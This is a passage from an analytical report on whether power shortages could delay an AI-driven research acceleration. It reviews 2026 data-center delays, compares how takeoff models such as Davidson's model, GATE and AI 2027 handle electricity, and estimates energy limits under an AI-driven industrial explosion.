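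Finance mostly limited the weaker companies. Shares in CoreWeave fell 23.6% in one week in October, and Anthropic may be able to leave a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't pay for its West Virginia data center or delivers it late (Financial Times, cited in 정, 2026, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*). The largest cloud companies could still borrow. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman projection that they will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026.

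Power delays can also strain a company's finances. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, and its free cash flow was negative $5 billion. Its shares fell more than 3% on news of its force majeure notice, because a site without electricity earns nothing while its bills continue.

Equipment delays are also hard to classify. A site waiting for a transformer is effectively waiting for power, while a site waiting for chillers is not, but a survey may count both as supply chain delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that manufacturers quote three to five years for one small part of a large transformer, the bushings for the tap changer, which adjusts the voltage. Some of the delays that Goldman attributes to the supply chain are therefore probably power delays.

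### How the constraint moves

When suppliers relieve one shortage, another tends to become the limit. Suppose that in one year suppliers can deliver chips for 20 GW of data centers, finished buildings for 22 GW and electricity for 24 GW. The industry adds 20 GW, because chips are the limit. If chipmakers then raise their output by half, the industry adds only 22 GW, because it runs out of buildings. If builders also catch up, it adds 24 GW before it runs out of power.

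Prices suggest that shortages have moved from one input to another. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) traces them from GPUs in 2023, when renting an H100 could cost more than $9 an hour, to memory in 2024 and 2025, CPUs in late 2025, hard disks in 2026, and then data centers. The order differs between companies. In late 2025, Microsoft was short of powered buildings while other buyers were still waiting for chips.

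In principle, what sits idle and what becomes expensive should reveal which constraint binds.

| Binding constraint | What sits idle | What becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Power | chips in storage | sites with electricity, generators |
| Chips or memory | powered buildings | chips, memory |
| Finance | sites with land and permits but no lender | loans to weaker companies |
| Labour or building equipment | chips and grid connections at unfinished buildings | electricians' wages, cooling equipment |

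Companies plan to avoid idle equipment. A developer that expects its grid connection in 2028 orders its chips for 2028, so power can slow development even when no chips are in storage. The price of renting a working GPU doesn't show which is the constraint, since it rises whether chips or power are short. A better test is to compare the price of a chip alone with the price of an empty building that has electricity. By late 2026 both were expensive, which suggests that the two constraints were similarly tight.

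Waiting times are clearer evidence that power has slowed development. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, far longer than the wait for chips or memory. But a long wait holds back only developers that neither applied early nor found a way around it, and the big cloud companies keep land in many places to avoid such delays.

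### "Months, not years"

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that getting power would probably add months, but not years, to the time it takes to build American data centers. Epoch said many executives were complaining about power both because it was difficult to get and because the ways around the grid can cost more, which gives companies an incentive to press for cheaper power.

CSIS had argued earlier that year that electricity was the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It considered access to advanced chips secondary, because the big cloud companies couldn't power the ones they had. Jason Tofsky, who runs Goldman's investment banking for digital infrastructure, went further in October 2026 and called power "probably the forever bottleneck". His job is to raise money for such infrastructure, and Goldman's own evidence is more mixed. Of the 86 projects it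 counted as canceled or significantly delayed since January, it linked 76 directly to local opposition. Some of that opposition comes from anger about electricity bills, but it is a political obstacle that would remain even where the grid had spare power.

For the industry overall, 2026 fits Epoch's forecast better. Abilene was at most a few months late, Goldman's figures imply an average delay of around five months under a pessimistic assumption, and SemiAnalysis barely had to change its forecast. CSIS ranked chips behind electricity, which looks wrong for a year when wafers and memory were so scarce. Still, New Mexico shows that a single site can lose years, which matters a great deal to a laboratory counting on it.

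Delays against a schedule are an easy test of Epoch's forecast because they leave out data centers that developers never scheduled because they couldn't get power. Developers also build first where electricity is easiest to get. Power has therefore slowed AI's growth more than the missed dates indicate, but no one has measured how much more.

Getting enough power will be harder over the next two years. *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Goldman expects capacity additions to rise from 13.6 GW in 2026 to 36.3 GW in 2027, and that another 52 GW could come online in 2028. Goldman expects Texas and Georgia to cope because many new power plants are on the way there. In the Mid-Atlantic, the central states and the Northwest, planned generation is small compared with demand, and Goldman thinks those regions may have to turn some data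 centers away.

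## How models of AI takeoff treat energy

The fourth premise is that a power shortage would delay a research cascade long enough to count as a stall. Researchers have built several formal models of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI systems go from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it. In principle, such a model could be used to estimate how many months of delay a shortage of a given number of gigawatts would cause. But the models that include a cascade have little detail about electricity. Some have no variable for it. Others include its price in the cost of computing, add a cost when computing expands quickly, or cap total computing.

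### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He assumes that the difference between the two is a matter of effective compute in training. His best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much as the first, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly the largest training run grows:

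effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

All three terms grow as people invest more, and they grow faster as AI takes over research and raises economic output. In the full model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI automation. When Davidson runs the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, the median is three years, and 80% of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

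Power is not one of the three terms. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects chip design and manufacturing to limit the world's supply of computing once governments and companies grasp what AI is worth. He estimates that worldwide spending on chips will grow about 22% a year, with a range of 10% to 40%. He bases this on the growth of the chip industry and TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. None of these comparisons involves power plants or transmission lines.

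Adding a power limit to Davidson's model might not change much, because its chip supply grows so slowly. If power use rose in step with spending on chips in the model, AI's demand would grow from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 90 GW at the end of 2030. Ostrovsky forecasts up to 100 GW for the United States alone. Developers have expanded much faster than Davidson assumed, so they may run into power limits that his model would never reach.

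Davidson also gives a simplified calculation showing that a pause in chip supply would matter little if it affected nothing else. Once the largest training run uses the biggest share of the world's chips that it can, its effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years, a continuous rate of about 92% a year. Growth in spending on chips contributes 22 of those 92 percentage points. If that spending stopped growing for two years while the other sources of growth continued, the largest run would reach any given level of effective compute about six months late (2 × 22 ÷ 92 years).

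That figure is probably too low. In the full model, software research also needs computing for experiments, so a pause would slow software progress too. The calculation also includes the full benefit of better chips for a developer, although a site with capped power gets that benefit only by replacing old chips.

Davidson's model measures hardware in operations per dollar, which creates another difficulty. If AI designers halved the price of a chip without reducing its energy use, the computing a developer could afford would double in the model, but a developer with no spare power couldn't run the extra chips. Computation per dollar and per watt have so far improved at about the same rate, so the simplification has mattered little. It would matter more in a cascade that cut the price of computation faster than the energy it uses.

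Davidson says his model ignores delays in developing and deploying AI, among other things. He uses his own judgement to adjust for these delays and for the chance of a sudden jump in capability. His personal 90th percentile for takeoff is 20 years, compared with the model's 12.5, but his median is the same as the model's, at three years.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025) includes more about energy. It is Epoch AI's model of an economy in which AI gradually automates all work. Each year an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

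Electricity enters first through its price, which helps set a ceiling on how much computing a dollar of hardware can ever buy. Epoch AI takes the physical limit on operations per joule that Ho and colleagues estimated. It multiplies this by the number of joules a dollar would buy if electricity fell from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and spreads the result over ten years. The ceiling comes to about 10²³ operations a year per dollar, compared with 10¹⁸ at the start of 2025. Progress slows as hardware approaches it:

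growth in hardware efficiency = growth without a ceiling × (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_0)

H is the current efficiency, H_0 the starting value and H_max the ceiling. If electricity never became cheaper than 10 cents, the ceiling would be ten times lower, at 10²². This would make no difference at the start, because the fraction equals 1 whatever the ceiling. After chips had improved tenfold, they would improve at 75% of the unrestricted rate instead of 80%. A tenfold difference in the price of electricity therefore has almost no effect in the years that matter for a cascade. The planner also doesn't pay for the electricity that runs the chips.

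The ceiling is probably too high as well. Epoch AI uses the limit for 4-bit arithmetic but takes the starting value from an H100's speed at 16 bits. By Epoch's own conversion, this mismatch raises the ceiling by a factor of about 16. Epoch allows for an error of up to a factor of 100 in either direction.

### A price for haste

GATE's second mechanism is an adjustment cost, which makes computing more expensive the faster the planner adds it. Rearranged to give the cost of a unit of computing relative to very slow expansion, the formula is

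cost multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The exponent χ, which is 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost rises. The timescale a is two years by default, but users can set it anywhere from one to four. Epoch AI bases the timescale on a study of 635 chip factories, which found that factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The timescale doesn't account for the time to power, but a user could represent slow grid connections by choosing a longer one.

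| Computing added each year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple, one-year timescale | Two years (default) | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (replaces worn-out chips only) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |
| 200% | 10 | 39 | 205 |

GATE's default premium for fast growth looks too steep for chips. The world's AI computing recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace the formula multiplies the price by about 15. GATE assumes an H100 costs roughly $40,000 before the premium, so the chip would have cost around $600,000. Buyers paid far less, though some of the premium may represent investment in new factories that chip prices don't yet include. GATE therefore seems to exaggerate the difficulty of adding chips while leaving out another obstacle, and the two errors partly cancel.

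Rising costs are also a poor way to model a queue. In GATE, the planner can always double the stock of computing within a year by paying enough. This is roughly true for a single laboratory that needs one more gigawatt, but not for an industry that suddenly wants 50 GW.

GATE has two further features that hide delays. It runs in one-year steps, so it can't show a delay of a few months. By default, its planner also knows in advance how much automation each increase in computing will bring. It would therefore order power plants years before a cascade, which real utilities are reluctant to do. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, but the planner still never has to queue for electricity.

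### GATE's heat limit

The third mechanism is a hard ceiling. Computers turn electricity into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much extra heat without warming. GATE therefore limits usable computing:

usable computing = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ C)

Q is the installed computing and C is the limit, by default 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. The planner loses about 1% of its computing when Q is 1% of C, and half when Q equals C.

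Epoch AI derives C by assuming that computers could use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year. That is about 1.6 million GW, more than 50,000 times the capacity of all AI data centers at the end of 2025. Even at the lowest setting, computers could use about 16,000 GW, as much as humanity now uses for everything. A limit this high could matter only after decades of growth or a very long cascade, so it is relevant to how far AI could eventually go but doesn't help estimate a delay in 2028.

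GATE also leaves out the fastest feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research themselves. Research in the model depends on how much money the planner spends. The rate of software progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.14, divided by current efficiency raised to the power 0.32. If spending rose in step with efficiency, progress would speed up only if the first exponent were larger than the second, and it is less than half as large. Epoch AI started from an exponent of 0.4 for research labour and cut it to 0.14 because extra money buys a less than proportional increase in research. With 0.4, the first exponent would be 1.25 times the second, and progress would accelerate. A laboratory whose researchers are programs could add more just by running more copies, so 0.4 suits a cascade better.

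Epoch AI's guide to the public version of GATE says that the model's results depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. It also says that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns. The GATE paper lists electricity supply as a subject for future work and says that including it could substantially change when and how widely people use AI.

### Power calculated after the fact

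In the compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Romeo Dean first estimates the supply of chips and then works out how much electricity they would need. Dean expects chip production to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year and the performance of each chip by 1.35, so that the world's AI computing grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year through 2027. This method can show that the electricity requirement is large, but not what would happen if the power came late.

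The later AI Futures model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, simulates in much more detail how AI systems take over coding and then the choice of experiments. It takes the growth of computing as given, so faster AI research in the model doesn't bring chips or power plants any sooner. A user could represent a power shortage by entering slower growth, but would have to estimate the size of the shortage separately.

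### Power as a ceiling on the largest training run

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030, and compared four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency, which is the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model and between chips. Training steps have to happen one after another, so adding chips eventually stops helping. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into multiples of the computing used to train GPT-4.

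| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across many sites (2–45 GW) | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit developers would reach, followed by chips. This supports the view that power can be the binding constraint. But the estimated ranges for power and chips overlap so much that the order is uncertain, and even if power is the first limit, the delay could be short or long.

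In Epoch AI's central estimates, the best-supplied company could gather about 8 GW for one training run spread over many sites. Epoch AI also calculated that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would need 6 GW, so 8 GW would support one about 13,000 times as large. The chip supply would allow one 45,000 times as large, more than three times the size that power allows. Training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so the power limit would delay the larger run by roughly ten or eleven months.

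Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power supply already looks too low. The study used mainly utilities' and analysts' growth forecasts to project that American data centers would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW available for AI. A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI expected AI to have more than 50 GW. Goldman's figures for 2025 to 2027 add up to about 58 GW of new American data center capacity, more than the 2024 study projected for the rest of the decade. A limit estimated from utilities' plans is likely to change as demand changes.

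The study also doesn't model AI systems speeding up research, or the supply of power responding to their success. Epoch AI notes that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity by planning three to five years ahead, but a developer surprised by a cascade would not have done that planning.

### A detailed energy system without a cascade

Kim and colleagues used the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), an energy-economics model that links energy supply, land use, emissions and the economy over many decades. In GCAM, AI competes with factories and households for electricity, so its demand affects electricity prices and generation. None of the takeoff models includes a similar mechanism.

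In the baseline scenario, American AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, or roughly a tenth of the country's electricity that year. The scenario keeps energy per operation constant, so their computing also takes 20 years to double. By comparison, the world's AI computing more than doubled in the past year.

Growth is this slow because the model ties demand for AI to income and prices. A 1% rise in income raises demand by 2.5%, and the income figures come from outside forecasts that assume an ordinary economy. AI doesn't speed up economic growth or improve itself in the model, so the scenarios can show how efficiency and demand might balance over decades, but not a self-reinforcing acceleration.

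GCAM would also miss a short delay, such as a two-year wait for a transformer in Virginia. It normally runs in five-year steps, and Kim and colleagues leave local grid constraints to future work.

### Two years without new power

The formula for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, allows a direct test. Suppose AI systems do all the research at two developers. The first doubles its power every year. The second gets no new power for two years, then doubles its power every year as well. The test measures how long each takes to make its software about a thousand times more efficient, which is ten doublings.

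With fixed power, each doubling takes q = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes T₁ years, ten take

T = T₁ × (q¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (q − 1)

or simply 10 × T₁ when r = 1. If power grows, the doublings still need the same total amount of computing, but the developer gets through it sooner. A developer whose power doubles every year does (2ᵗ − 1) ÷ ln 2 years' worth of computing in t years, counted at its starting capacity. It therefore finishes after log₂(1 + T × ln 2) years.

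The starting speed matters too. Davidson expects human-level AI to increase software research effort more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency doubles about once a year. This suggests that the first doubling would take about a month. The last column uses a first doubling time of six months instead, which is slightly faster than the recent pace.

| r | Power doubles every year | No new power for two years | Delay | Delay if the first doubling takes six months |
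|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 months | 94 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 24 months | 41 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 24 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 10 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month | 14 months |

At r = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, a cascade that starts fast is over before the power shortage matters. At r = 0.7, the same shortage causes a delay of almost a year and a half. If the cascade starts slowly, the delay is more than a year at every value of r in the table. A skeptic and an optimist could therefore agree about the grid and still disagree about whether the fourth premise is true.

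A temporary power shortage can delay the cascade by at most its own length, and no delay in the table exceeds that limit. This is because when power starts growing again, the second developer is where the first was two years earlier, but with better software. A ten-year delay would therefore need a shortage of about ten years.

If power were frozen permanently and r were 0.5, ten doublings on fixed computing would take 84 years, compared with about six if power doubled every year. If better chips raised a site's computing by a third every year, those times would fall to about 11 years without new power and about four and a half with power doubling every year. Even so, a low r combined with a lasting shortage is the case that "stall" fairly describes.

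The test's assumptions favor software progress. It keeps r constant through all ten doublings and ignores training time, duplicated effort and, most importantly, the need for experiments. If experiments were a strict bottleneck (σ = 0), progress would depend on computing alone, and the two-year freeze would delay it by 23 months even with r = 1.2 and a fast start. The length of the delay therefore depends at least as much on σ as on what electric utilities do.

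### What an adequate model would need

A better model would first separate power from money. Davidson multiplies operations per dollar by dollars, so more spending always buys more computing. With chips and power as separate inputs, the scarcer one would set the limit:

usable computing = the smaller of (capacity of the installed chips) and (computation per joule × power)

The power term would need to track orders by delivery year, because the electricity available in 2029 depends on turbines and grid connections that developers ordered between 2024 and 2028. It would also need to include several power sources with different lead times and prices. An unexpected cascade could then draw only on the quick sources, such as rented generators, whereas more power would be available for one that investors had expected.

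The model would also have to represent both individual companies and the world total, and allow a laboratory to move computers from serving users to research. Without such transfers, it would overestimate the harm from a shortage in the first year.

Two of the numbers that a takeoff model with a power limit needs, r and σ, are still uncertain enough to change its answer from weeks to years. The engineering data are better. Since 2024, developers and manufacturers have published enough about sites, orders and waiting times for a modeller to check whether simulated data centers open when the real ones did. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a working public version of Davidson's model, so a researcher could add a power limit to it instead of building a new model.

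## Energy needs if AI also expands chip factories and power plants

Once AI research has used up its software gains, it can keep accelerating only with more computing. In Forethought's scenario of a thousandfold software gain, later progress depends on better chips and more of them. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, while computation per joule has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year. If software stopped improving, developers would need to increase their power use about sevenfold every year to maintain the tenfold pace.

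AI might improve chips' energy efficiency faster, but developers would still need more power. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary digital chips could become 120 times as efficient. Even if AI achieved that whole improvement at once and owners replaced every chip, a thousandfold increase in computing would take about eight times as much power as in late 2025, or 250 GW instead of 30 GW.

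### Seven doublings

AI's power capacity has recently doubled about once a year. The table projects that trend forward and compares it with the world's electricity use in 2025.

| End of year | AI's power capacity | Added during the year | Compared with world electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 60 GW | 30 GW | 1.7% |
| 2028 | 240 GW | 120 GW | 7% |
| 2030 | 960 GW | 480 GW | 26% |
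| 2032 | 3,840 GW | 1,920 GW | 106% |

The think tank Ember puts annual world electricity generation at 31,779 terawatt-hours, an average of about 3,630 GW, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts consumption lower, at 28,600 terawatt-hours, or about 3,260 GW. AI's electricity use would reach either figure in just under seven doublings. It would take about half a year longer if the chips averaged 70% of their maximum power.

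The trend would become hard to sustain well before 2032. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), world electricity generation grew by over 850 terawatt-hours in 2025, equivalent to about 97 GW of continuous power. In 2028, AI alone would need more new power than that. Unless people start building power plants much faster than they do now, AI's doublings would have to slow down within a few years.

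### How far growth could go

Forethought's estimates of the physical limits allow for far more than seven doublings. Its estimate for software is 12 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes that the first AI systems to match top experts will need about 10²⁹ operations of training, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because brains evolved within biological limits.

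The six orders of magnitude for chips are roughly the gap in energy efficiency between present designs and Landauer's limit. The five from energy on Earth combine two factors. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and assumed that this share could rise 100-fold. It also estimated that solar power could increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000-fold, which gives a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing the sun's entire output in space would add a further nine orders of magnitude.

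Forethought presents this as a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before it reached the limits. The estimate for space is the most speculative. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that people rarely work out how hard it would be to build a Dyson sphere, which is a vast array of structures surrounding the sun to collect its light.

The estimate for Earth, roughly 1 to 3 million GW for AI, has some independent support because the range includes GATE's default heat limit of about 1.6 million GW. But both figures depend on how much sunlight reaches the planet, so some agreement was likely.

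A distant limit also doesn't show how fast AI could approach it. A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings, so AI would reach the limit in about 18 years at one doubling a year. At 2.8% a year, the rate at which the world's electricity demand grew in 2025, it would take more than 450 years.

### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to speed up construction as well as research. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that robots could build factories that make more robots, which would make growth in physical production self-reinforcing. They expect this to start after a software cascade and to run more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years.

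In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three phases, people still do the physical work and AI systems direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them and coordinate construction sites. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers who move into manual jobs. They multiply these to get a roughly tenfold increase in output. This seems optimistic for power plants, because faster crews would still have to wait for transformers.

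Robots take over the physical work in the second phase. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the robots and their factories could double.

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
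- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for another robot in five months. The need to build new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on the history of other industries. If that took three doublings, the first three would last three years in total, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In the final phase, microscopic machines might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough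 research note too.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar rate from more detailed data. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work with 2017 methods and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double roughly every year. People now consume about four fifths of output, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

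Getting from today's economy to that one takes longer. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in the next two. The United States uses an average of about 460 GW, so on this schedule it would gain about 460 GW in the first four years and 920 GW in the next two. If American data centers account for half of AI's 60 GW at the end of 2026 and keep doubling every year, they will need another 450 GW in the first four years and 1,440 GW in the next two. An industrial explosion on Binder's schedule could support yearly doublings for about four years, but only if the new factories and everyone else used almost none of the new electricity.

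The robots would also need power. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes about 1 kilowatt for each robot's body, and its central figures imply another 0.4 kilowatts per robot for data center computing. A hundred million robots would therefore use about 140 gigawatts, or 4% of the world's electricity.

### Energy payback

Building a power source takes energy, for example to smelt aluminum and purify silicon. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its construction used. This sets a speed limit on an energy system that grows by using its own output:

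highest growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

shortest doubling time = payback time × ln 2

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds payback times of around one year for current energy sources. With a payback time of exactly one year, an energy system could double in a little over eight months. For large solar plants in an economy that runs on electricity, Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years, which allows a doubling every 13 months if all the electricity goes into building more solar plants. If half of it went to AI and other uses, a doubling would take at least 26 months.

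Solar generation has doubled roughly every three years, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). This is much slower than its energy payback time would allow, so payback does not limit solar power today. AI could also draw on the rest of the world's energy supply for a while. At Binder's payback time of 1.6 years, building enough solar plants for the 120 GW that AI would add in 2028 would take about 5% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Building enough for the 1,920 GW it would add in 2032 would take 83%. Payback would therefore become a serious limit at about the seventh doubling.

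Engineers might be able to loosen this limit. Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, but an economy that doubles every few months could replace its panels every year. Binder sketches a panel made of thin plastic film, which robots would roll out across the ground and staple down. Including iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. After allowing for factories and construction delays, Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days.

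This design shows that physics permits much faster growth, but it is a poor guide to the first years of a cascade because Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. The panels need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and engineers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year.

Cheap energy also wouldn't remove the other limits. In Binder's model, making energy free raises the economy's highest growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Readers of Part 1 objected that leading-edge chip factories would be the hardest thing to multiply. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders could compensate for long lead times by making the industry larger. Part 4 concedes that chips and robots might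 be a tighter limit than energy. If so, AI's demand for power would grow more slowly than in the table of doublings, and a power shortage would matter less.

### What would stay slow

Builders commit steel, machines and labour to a plant long before it produces anything. In a fast-growing economy this is costly, because the same resources could have been multiplying elsewhere. If all new capital takes L years on average to become useful, growth slows to

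growth rate = growth rate without delays × e^(−growth rate × L)

The table starts from 0.79 a year, Binder's result in Part 1 for an automated economy whose factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency.

| Average delay (L) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 27 months |
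| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months |

Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates the delay for each industry and calculates a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the table's second row.

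Of the steps in expanding chip factories and power plants, AI could probably shorten crew training the most. It could guide beginners through many tasks, and robots could gain a skill by copying software. Licensing rules might still require a qualified person on site.

Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction that AI cannot speed up much in an ordinary mix, and engineers commonly specify the strength it must reach after 28 days. But builders can already use faster-setting mixes or parts cast in a factory, so concrete is unlikely to delay a power plant by more than a few weeks.

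Mining is harder to assess. Binder estimates that as miners turn to poorer deposits, metals such as copper and nickel will need two to three times as much equipment per ton, and that this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. The estimate leaves out the time it takes to open a mine, which is often more than a decade. AI could speed up exploration and design, and robots could dig, but a new mine would still need permits and roads. Existing mines can expand sooner than new ones can open.

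AI could write permit applications, carry out the engineering studies and help officials check them. It could not shorten a public comment period or an appeal that the law guarantees. As with grid connections, a developer can apply years ahead only if it expects the demand.

Waste heat is a physical limit that more labour cannot remove, though it is far off. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so adding 1% to the heat the Earth must radiate, as at GATE's limit, would warm it by about 0.7°C, ignoring climate feedbacks. The 3,840 GW in the table of doublings would warm it by less than 0.002°C. Carbon dioxide would become a problem much sooner if the new plants burned coal or gas. Solar panels add less heat than other sources because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight.

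Public consent is the step AI can speed up least, at least in a democracy. American voters rejected nearly every local data center measure in November 2026, and an industrial explosion would require far more construction. Binder argues that opponents could slow the build-out but could hardly stop it, because it would move to another state or country and make the places that accepted it rich. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part if a cascade depends on heavy industry, since they have permissive rules and can expand industry quickly.

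This argument requires only one willing country, but that country would also need chips, and a few governments control who can buy the best ones. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but not how likely it was. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, likewise calls explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted. It leaves open how strongly regulators would respond and how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth.
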